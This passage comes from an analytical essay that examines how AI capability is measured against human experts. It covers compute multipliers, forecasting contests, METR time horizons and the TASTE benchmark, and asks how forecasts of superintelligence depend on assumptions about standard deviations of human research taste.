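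| Assumed spread | Best of three, relative to median | Opus 5.5, relative to median | Opus 5.5 in SDs of the logs | Lead in best-to-median gaps, raw | Lead in best-to-median gaps, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile is 3.7 times the median | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 90th percentile is 29 times the 10th | 3.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

With the narrower spread, Opus 5.5 exceeds the best expert by more than twice the best-to-median gap on either scale. With the wider spread, it falls just short of that margin on the raw scale and far short on the log scale. Even if we knew that the narrower spread was right, the experiment's 95% interval would put Opus 5.5 anywhere from 1.2 SDs above the median, a level that one expert in eight reaches, to 4.3 SDs, which fewer than one in 100,000 reach.

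These figures also use the best of three as the best human. With the narrower spread, the best of 1,000 experts would be 3.7 times as efficient as the median, slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 at 3.3. With the wider spread, the best of 1,000 would be 58 times as efficient, far ahead of Opus 5.5. A multiplier of 2.3 is therefore compatible with passing the doubled-gap test against the experts who took part and with losing to the best expert in the field.

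### Beyond the best expert's score

Once an AI model has passed the expert's final score, a direct comparison in chip time measures only how quickly the model reached that score. Two models that reach it after 10 hours would each get a multiplier of 4, even if one then stopped improving and the other went on to double the score.

Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing the newest models with an earlier AI model, Opus 5.0, instead of with people. They then multiply the result by an estimated ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts, which they get from models they can compare with both. This resembles the chains of opponents in engine chess and needs a similar assumption, that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. The chain can continue as better models appear. A future multiplier of 50 would still be in units of an expert's chip time, but it might apply to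 scores that no expert could reach in any amount of time.

A second measure, the "performance multiplier", compares final scores regardless of time. It assigns 0 to a deliberately weak solution and 1 to the best expert's result. Opus 5.5 gets 1.14, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.31. A 14% better score and a 130% gain in efficiency can both be right, because scores tend to improve slowly late in a run, so a small lead in score can correspond to a large lead in time.

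The 14% depends on the choice of weak solution, however. If the weak solution has an error of 4.0, the expert 3.0 and the AI model 2.86, the model scores 1.14. A better weak solution, with an error of 3.5, would raise that score to 1.28 without any change in the expert's result or the model's. Chip time doesn't have this problem because it has a true zero.

The two measures also give different rates of progress. Since December 2025 the best compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The measures can also give different results on whether a model has caught up with the experts. Opus 4.8 had a performance multiplier of 1.01 but a compute multiplier of 0.84, though both intervals include 1.

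Compute seems the better measure for an AI company, which has to buy or ration chip time. But TasteVal's experiments run one at a time, with quick, reliable scoring that real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt these harder versions and might have done worse on them too.

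### Forecasts scored by events

Forecasts are scored against actual events, so a machine's score can keep improving after it has passed every human. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular comparison called FutureEval. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots, also scored as a team, by 0.26 points per question. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

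Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of one point means giving about 1% more probability to what happened, and a lead of 20 points means giving 22% more. These are ratios of probabilities, so they mean the same thing whoever is forecasting and don't require a human SD.

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to establish who was better. Its *p*-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the bots could plausibly have been anywhere from 6 points worse than the professionals to 6 points better. That range is wide compared with how much anyone could improve on a good forecaster. If an event has a true probability of 70% and the professionals say 60%, even someone who knows the true probability would beat them by only 2.2 points on average. Metaculus would need about eight times as many questions to detect a lead that small, assuming the same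 variation between questions.

Chance therefore also limits how far a machine can outperform the best human. If the best human were usually within ten percentage points of the true probabilities, no machine, however intelligent, could lead by more than a few points. A threshold of twice the gap between the best and median humans could easily exceed that limit, since weaker forecasters can trail by 20 points or more.

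The result also depends on whether teams or individuals are compared. The two teams scored almost the same, but four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot, so the bots had not caught up by a definition based on the best human. Pooling more bots didn't help either, as Wilson found that a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

Percentiles vary even more with the reference group. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who answered most of the questions, which put it below the median of that group.

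ForecastBench, another comparison, shows that an index derived from a score can lose that score's advantages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *The copier line*, a statistical analysis of the benchmark, points out that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months while their underlying score stayed the same. The index fell because the value used to rescale it rose by 37%.

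### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's ability in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as a task's length. It then fits a logistic curve to each AI model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

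Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A time horizon is measured in hours, which have a true zero and are easy to understand, but it doesn't show how far a system is above the best human. Many professionals can finish a task that takes a week, so a one-week horizon is not superhuman by itself. The measure also leaves out how fast the system works. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system could be superhuman in speed long before its horizon looked unusual.

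The unit depends on which people do the work. If all the contractors had been twice as fast, every task would be half as long and so would every AI model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

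Failed attempts cause a related problem. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours and two others give up after 20. Using only the successful times gives the task a length of 6 hours (their geometric mean), even though half the people gave up. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. People who finish harder tasks are also likely to be more skilled, so an hour on a hard task may represent more skill than an hour on an easy one. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but the reanalysis could not test this.

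When nobody finishes a task, someone has to estimate how long it would take. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that METR's long tasks rely on such guesses more often than its short ones. She put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer. These tasks make it possible to measure better models, but the added range depends on people's guesses about how long they would need.

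A task that no person could finish has no human completion time to estimate. A working life is about 80,000 hours, roughly 2,000 times GPT-6 Astra's horizon, and at the present doubling time the best models would reach it in a little over three years. METR could describe still longer tasks by a team's total hours, but the hours of separate tasks don't add up to one longer task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could do them in an hour.

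Equal ratios of human completion time also aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. We can't assume that a tenfold increase beyond the range of the data would match either in difficulty.

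### When experts supply the answers

The November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. This is good evidence that the models did badly, but human judges can give credit only for merits they recognise.

The problem is clearest when people's opinions serve as the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

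The test has 92 pairs of proposals. The "correct" answer for each pair is the preference of one researcher, who had to report strong confidence in the scores and put the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues compared these answers with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion, and the two matched on 77% of pairs. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

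Claude Fable 5 matched the answers 60% of the time, the best result among the AI models. Nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points either way.

A much better judge than these researchers might not score much higher than they do. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it 87% of the time. Two researchers will then agree on 77% of pairs, including a few where both are wrong. A perfect judge would match the answer key on only 87% of pairs, because the key is wrong on the rest. The gap between a typical researcher and a perfect judge would be ten points, which is no larger than the margin of error on a single AI model's score.

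If the researchers share some mistakes, a perfect judge could score lower than they do. Suppose they all prefer the worse proposal in one pair in five, perhaps because it uses a fashionable method. To agree with each other on 77% of all pairs, each must then pick the better proposal in 83% of the remaining pairs. A perfect judge would match the key on only 66% of all pairs, while a model that had learned the researchers' shared preferences, including the mistaken ones, would match it on 86%.

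This example is hypothetical, and Fable 5's 60% score probably doesn't conceal exceptional ability. But part of the low score seems to come from using a different criterion. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it matched the key on only about four of the other 18 pairs, compared with the nine expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found that AI models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question in its prompt, which the researchers had been told to disregard. That is a fault if the goal is to predict these researchers' opinions, but the scores don't show which proposals would have led to better research.

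Human graders don't always impose such a low ceiling. People can often recognise a good proof or design that they couldn't have produced, and a good explanation may change their minds. In TASTE, discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%, partly because some had misread a proposal the first time. TASTE fixes its answer key before the model answers. If the model could explain its choices before the researchers settled on their scores, a model with better judgement than theirs would have some chance of correcting the key.

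The more reliable remedy is to carry out the proposals and see which produce useful results. TasteVal can do something like this because its experiments take hours and have measurable outcomes. Testing a proposal about the risks of future AI systems would take much longer, because the relevant evidence may not exist for years.

### When a ratio is enough

Many practical questions don't require measuring human spread. A company choosing between Opus 5.5 and a human expert for work like TasteVal's needs to know how much chip time each would use, what each would cost and how good the result would be. Learning that Opus 5.5 was 1.5 or 2.8 SDs above the median expert wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, if the best radiologist misses one tumour in 50 and a machine misses one in 500, the machine misses a tenth as many, whatever the spread among other radiologists.

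A poor choice of human reference distorts a ratio, but less than it distorts a threshold based on doubling the gap between the best and median humans. Suppose the best expert in the field is twice as efficient as TasteVal's human baseline. Opus 5.5's lead over the best human would fall from 2.3 times to 1.15 times. A threshold set above the best human by twice the best-to-median gap on a log scale would rise eightfold, because it is proportional to the cube of the best human's efficiency.

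Such ratios are most useful when both sides can achieve the same result and differ only in the time, money or computing they need. They don't automatically apply to larger projects. TasteVal's multiplier compares research with one chip running one experiment at a time, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that doubling the speed on the same chip doesn't mean needing half as many chips. A ratio of success rates also doesn't show how valuable the successes are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative and later improvements would matter less.

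If no human can achieve the result, the ratio is infinite for any machine that can, whether barely or easily. Comparing two such machines by chip time would give a finite ratio, but the reference would then be a machine rather than a human.

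## Expert estimates and forecasts in standard deviations

Forecasts of superintelligence concern abilities that no experiment has tested, and several forecasters express those abilities in SDs of human researchers. The AI Futures Model does so most explicitly. It converts computing power into SDs of research taste and then into research value, which it uses to estimate how quickly AI would improve itself.

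### From computing power to research value

The model's assumption about researchers at a leading AI company is the source of the earlier lognormal example, in which someone at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. At *s* SDs above the median, the value relative to the median is

*T* = e<sup>0.423*s*</sup>,

and each extra SD multiplies the value by 1.53.

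An AI system's taste rises by a fixed number of SDs each time its effective compute grows tenfold. Effective compute counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in algorithms, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the chips doubles it. The AI Futures Project estimated the rate from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. Its median parameters in December 2025 imply about 1.35 SDs per tenfold increase, which makes each experiment 1.77 times as valuable.

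If the top human researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, they are about 3.1 SDs above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher whose lead over the top human is twice that gap would be 9.3 SDs above the median. Under the exponential relationship between SDs and value, this corresponds to 51 times the median value.

The April 2025 forecast in AI 2027 defined this milestone by the value of labour instead of by rarity. Its wording combines two rules. One puts the machine two doublings further above the top researcher than the top researcher is above the median, and the other puts it twice as far above on a logarithmic scale. The rules agree only if the top researcher is worth four times the median, which is close enough to 3.7 that the difference is minor.

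The change from value to rarity matters more. The two definitions give the same threshold if value keeps rising exponentially with SDs above the human range, but not if extra SDs become less valuable there. A machine at 9.3 SDs that was worth only 20 median researchers would meet the newer definition but not the older one, which requires a value of about 51.

### When better taste improves itself

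Better taste helps a company find better algorithms, which increase effective compute and so improve the AI's taste further. In the model, the growth rate of software efficiency, *S*, is proportional to *T*/*S*<sup>β</sup>, where *T* is taste and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With no additional chips or coding ability, taste grows as *S*<sup>*m*</sup>, so the growth rate is proportional to *S*<sup>*m*−β</sup>. If *m* is larger than β, progress keeps accelerating through taste alone.

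In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave median estimates of 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for β. With these values, each doubling of research speed would take 2<sup>β/*m*−1</sup>, or 1.2, times as long as the one before. But his estimates were uncertain enough that 38% of the simulations showed acceleration.

The human spread affects *m*, which is proportional to both the SDs gained per tenfold increase in effective compute and the logarithm of the top-to-median ratio. Raising that ratio from 3.7 to about 5.3 would switch Lifland's median case from slowing down to speeding up. Answers from the professors surveyed by Bertolotti and colleagues imply a ratio of 58, but that figure is an upper bound and covers overall productivity.

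In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the taste parameters in response to a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, apparently the experiment that Jaffe and Sherburn later published as TasteVal. Lifland raised both of his parameters. Brendan Halstead, giving his own for the first time, chose higher values for both. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his because his slope, which controls how quickly AI gains SDs of taste, was already the highest. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the formulas above, with everything else held at Lifland's December medians.

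| Forecaster | Slope | Top-to-median ratio | Value at the doubled gap | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 51 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 64 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 82 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 64 | 0.89 |

The three forecasters work together, use the same model and agree fairly closely about human researchers, but their taste parameters range from values that imply slowing progress to values that imply accelerating progress. The same update also changed the model to include the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, which reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating research to superintelligence).

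### Research ideas fifty times better

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, questioned the exponential after discussing the model with its authors. He wrote that he had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the human median could find research ideas 50 times better. His doubt applies to one of the model's main milestones, the superintelligent AI researcher, which is at almost exactly that level.

The modellers replied that the full model limits taste, so value rises more slowly than an exponential, which is a good approximation only around the human range. This makes the far end of the curve more plausible, but it doesn't show where the curve starts to flatten. The AI Futures Project also says that the limits of intelligence usually have little effect on the takeoff to superintelligence. If so, they don't change the value at 9 SDs much either, which leaves Kwa's question unanswered.

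The second reply was a survey of 12 people, which the modellers said to take with "a huge grain of salt". They compared the value each SD adds between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with the value each SD adds between the median and the top. A ratio of 1 would support the exponential. The median ratio was 1.01 assuming the top researcher was the best of 1,000, and 0.95 assuming the best of 100.

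The difference between these figures is puzzling. The 90th percentile is 1.28 SDs above the median, so the distance from there to the top is 59% of the distance from the median to the top in a group of 1,000, but 45% in a group of 100. If the answers stayed the same, a calculation that assumes the smaller group should give a ratio about 30% higher. The ratio fell instead, so something else in the calculation must have changed.

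Still, both ratios are close to 1, which is some evidence that experts see roughly constant proportional returns within the human range. But twelve answers give an imprecise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the median answer in the wider population of experts would run from about the third-lowest to the third-highest answer. The survey could distinguish 0.95 from 1.01 only if the experts agreed very closely.

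That distinction matters a great deal at 9.3 SDs. Suppose the top of 1,000 researchers is worth 3.7 times the median, and the proportional gain from each SD rises or falls steadily along the scale. A ratio of 1.01 then implies that the machine is worth 61 median researchers, and a ratio of 0.95 implies 20. Both curves give the same values for the median and top researchers and are almost indistinguishable in between.

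Surveying more people would narrow the uncertainty about the curve up to 3.1 SDs, but two thirds of the distance to the milestone would still be beyond anyone the respondents had worked with. An experiment like TasteVal could replace opinions about the human part of the curve with measurements. Extending the curve past that part would still require a theory of why taste is valuable, or results from machines that had already passed the best people.

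Kwa also questioned how the model combines researchers. In the model, AI systems replace the people they outperform, and the company's taste is the average over everyone who remains. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, a top researcher worth 3.7 would contribute only about 0.3% of the total. Kwa thought this was too low, because the best people set research directions for others. The modellers had planned to replace the average but ran out of time. If Kwa is right, a few SDs at the top could be worth much more to a laboratory than the individual ratio of 3.7 suggests.

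### Six SDs above the human range

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the year after AI fully automates AI research. He estimates that each tenfold increase adds about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of ability within a profession and also allows three times as many copies to run 1.25 times as fast. On these estimates, AI would start the year about 1 SD below the best humans in a typical research field and finish it about 6 SDs above them.

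Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 is close to the 1.35 implied by the AI Futures Model, but the figures he bases it on vary a lot. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. He compared the two on exams with known human scores, and GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the American law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. Training curves for the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggested 2 to 4 SDs per tenfold increase, and the relation between human brain size and IQ suggested 2 to 6.

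Exam SDs also come from a different population than SDs within a profession. If ability were normally distributed and a profession admitted only the top 1% of people, the SD within the profession would be about 0.31 of the whole population's. An improvement of one SD on the exam would then be more than three SDs within the profession. Greenblatt acknowledges mixing the two kinds of SD but doubts that it matters much compared with his other sources of error.

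He also considered a model based on rank, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank among professionals by a factor of 20. Going from 2,000th place to 100th counts as the same improvement as going from 100th to 5th, and an AI that was already first would keep moving up past imagined people on other Earths. For a profession of two million people, the rank model puts AI after a year at about 7 SDs above the median, or one person in two trillion, while the SD model puts it at 11 SDs, or one person in 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

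Greenblatt prefers SDs to rank for measuring ability above the human range because of Go. He thinks the best Go program anyone could build today would beat the best player from a billion Earths, and a model based on rank would predict that reaching such an advantage takes too long. But near the top of the human range, he expects the SD model to predict progress that is too fast. He therefore trusts different scales on either side of the best human, while a definition of superintelligence needs a single scale that spans that point.

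Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends at around 7 to 9 SDs because of physical limits on the brain. If that also holds for the AI Futures Project's narrower group of researchers, the project's threshold of 9.3 SDs is past the limit, and no number of parallel Earths would produce a person at that level. Greenblatt avoids this problem by extending whatever underlying quantity makes people differ, instead of imagining more people. This makes sense if such a quantity exists and keeps its bell-curve scale, but nobody has identified one for research ability.

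His post also suggests measuring the gap between the median researcher and the best by the time AI takes to cross it, which doesn't depend on the shape of the human distribution. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few. If it then makes five years' worth of progress in one year, it gains 2.5 such gaps in that year and passes the doubled gap in under ten months. This method assumes that the next gap is as easy to cross as the last one, but forecasters could measure the first crossing as it happened.

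### A constant speed-up for every SD

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, makes an assumption much like the exponential one, that each additional SD multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor. In his hypothetical example, making researchers one SD better is as useful as tripling their number, and tripling their number speeds up progress by half, so the factor is 1.5 per SD. At 9.3 SDs, the combined factor is 43, close to the AI Futures Model's 51.

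Davidson's model treats better researchers as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. In his example, an improvement of 9.3 SDs is equivalent to multiplying the workforce by about 26,000. He accepts that no number of average researchers could match a super-genius, and that adding more people would eventually stop helping. His model assumes the opposite on both points, and he hopes that these two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out. They do if every SD is equally valuable, but this is disputed.

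His estimates of the returns to effective compute also vary. His main parameters imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes researchers' progress 4 times as fast. When he recalculated this from AI 2027's survey of researchers and Greenblatt's view of the human range, he got 2.2 times. A millionfold increase would make progress about 4,100 times as fast by the first estimate and about 110 times as fast by the second.

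Part of the difficulty was choosing the right human comparison. Davidson first used the survey's estimate that replacing everyone at an actual laboratory with top researchers would speed up progress 2.5 times. But an actual laboratory already has some top researchers. For a laboratory staffed entirely by median researchers, the estimate was 6.25 times, and using it raised his result from 1.5 to 2.2.

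The returns could also increase above the human range. One of Davidson's readers argued that the first mind to surpass all others would easily find many ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone before it. Davidson suggested testing for this effect among people by checking whether the best researcher's advantage over the tenth-best is surprisingly large. Greenblatt thinks that returns could diminish sharply just beyond the human range even if they don't appear to diminish within it. Assuming constant returns per SD is a compromise between these possibilities, and data on people can't rule out either.

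### Why the SAT appears in the definition

The definition of superintelligence covers many kinds of work besides research, and it needs a median and a best human for each. If these were drawn from the people who do each job, the bar would depend on how selective the job is. Suppose ten million people trained for a profession and their ability followed a bell curve. The best would be about 5.2 SDs above the median of everyone who trained. The bar is above the best practitioner by twice the gap between the best and the median practitioner, so it would be 15.6 SDs above that median if all ten million were allowed to practise. If only the top 1% were allowed to practise, the best practitioner would be the same person, but the median practitioner would already be at 2.6 SDs on the same scale, and the bar would fall to 10.4 SDs.

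Stricter entry requirements would therefore make superintelligence easier to achieve. The AI Futures Project avoids this by using the same imagined population of trained SAT-takers as the reference group for both surgeons and shop assistants.

However, the estimate of 3.7 is for researchers at AI companies, whom employers have selected for research skill, so it doesn't show how the typical SAT-taker would perform after the same training. The milestone for a superintelligent AI researcher still uses the company's actual researchers, so the model's two doubled gaps are based on different populations. The AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

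### How much the forecasts depend on the unit

AI 2027 estimated how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or additional computing power. Getting from a superhuman coder to an AI that matched the best researcher would take about four years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10, unless the coder already had the missing skills. The next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, would take 19 years, with an interval from 2.3 to 380. The last step, to superintelligence in every field, would take 95 years, with an interval from 2.4 to a million. The intervals widen as the forecast moves further above the best human. The upper end is about 7 times the lower end for the first step, 165 times for the second, and 400,000 times for the third.

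The simulation turned the median of 19 years into about four months, because AI would multiply the speed of research by 25 at the first milestone and by 250 at the second. This speedup shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the relative uncertainty about the distance.

The choice of scale alone can change the wait severalfold. The table starts with an AI that equals the best researcher and uses the December 2025 rate of 1.35 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute. The ordinary pace is Greenblatt's estimate of recent growth, about fifteenfold a year. The fast pace is his figure of millionfold growth in the first year after full automation, assumed to be steady.

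| Rule for the doubled gap | SDs above the best human | Growth in effective compute | Time at ordinary pace | Time at fast pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value, best of 1,000 | 2.1 | 38-fold | 1.3 years | 3 months |
| SDs, best of 100 | 4.7 | 2,800-fold | 2.9 years | 7 months |
| SDs, best of 1,000 | 6.2 | 38,000-fold | 3.9 years | 9 months |
| SDs, best of a million | 9.5 | 11 million-fold | 6.0 years | 14 months |

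For the same 1,000 researchers, the wait is about three times as long if the gap doubles in SDs rather than in raw value. These figures leave out the feedback from better taste, which would change the longer waits most, shortening them if progress accelerated and lengthening them if it slowed.

In the AI Futures Model, the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves, measured in SDs. The top-to-median ratio and the number of gaps between the best researcher and expert-level performance in other fields also have large effects. With Lifland's December parameters, 26% of simulations made this transition within a year and 43% within three years. He raised the three-year figure to 60% in his personal forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. He was therefore also very uncertain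 about matters unrelated to the human spread.

The date when AI automates research depends much less on human SDs. Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons included faster growth in METR's time horizons and the performance of new models, but not a change in the estimate of research taste.

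Kwa's own forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, does not treat research taste as a separate skill. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The model estimates the fraction *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do, and people concentrate on the rest. If AI never holds up the work, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human labour, or 100 times as much when *f* is 99%. Kwa's median forecast reaches 99% in 2032, and his simulations typically produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

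This approach avoids the argument about value per SD, but it can't measure distance above the best human because a share of tasks can't exceed 100%. Kwa therefore presents his model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. He adds that progress after automation could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient.
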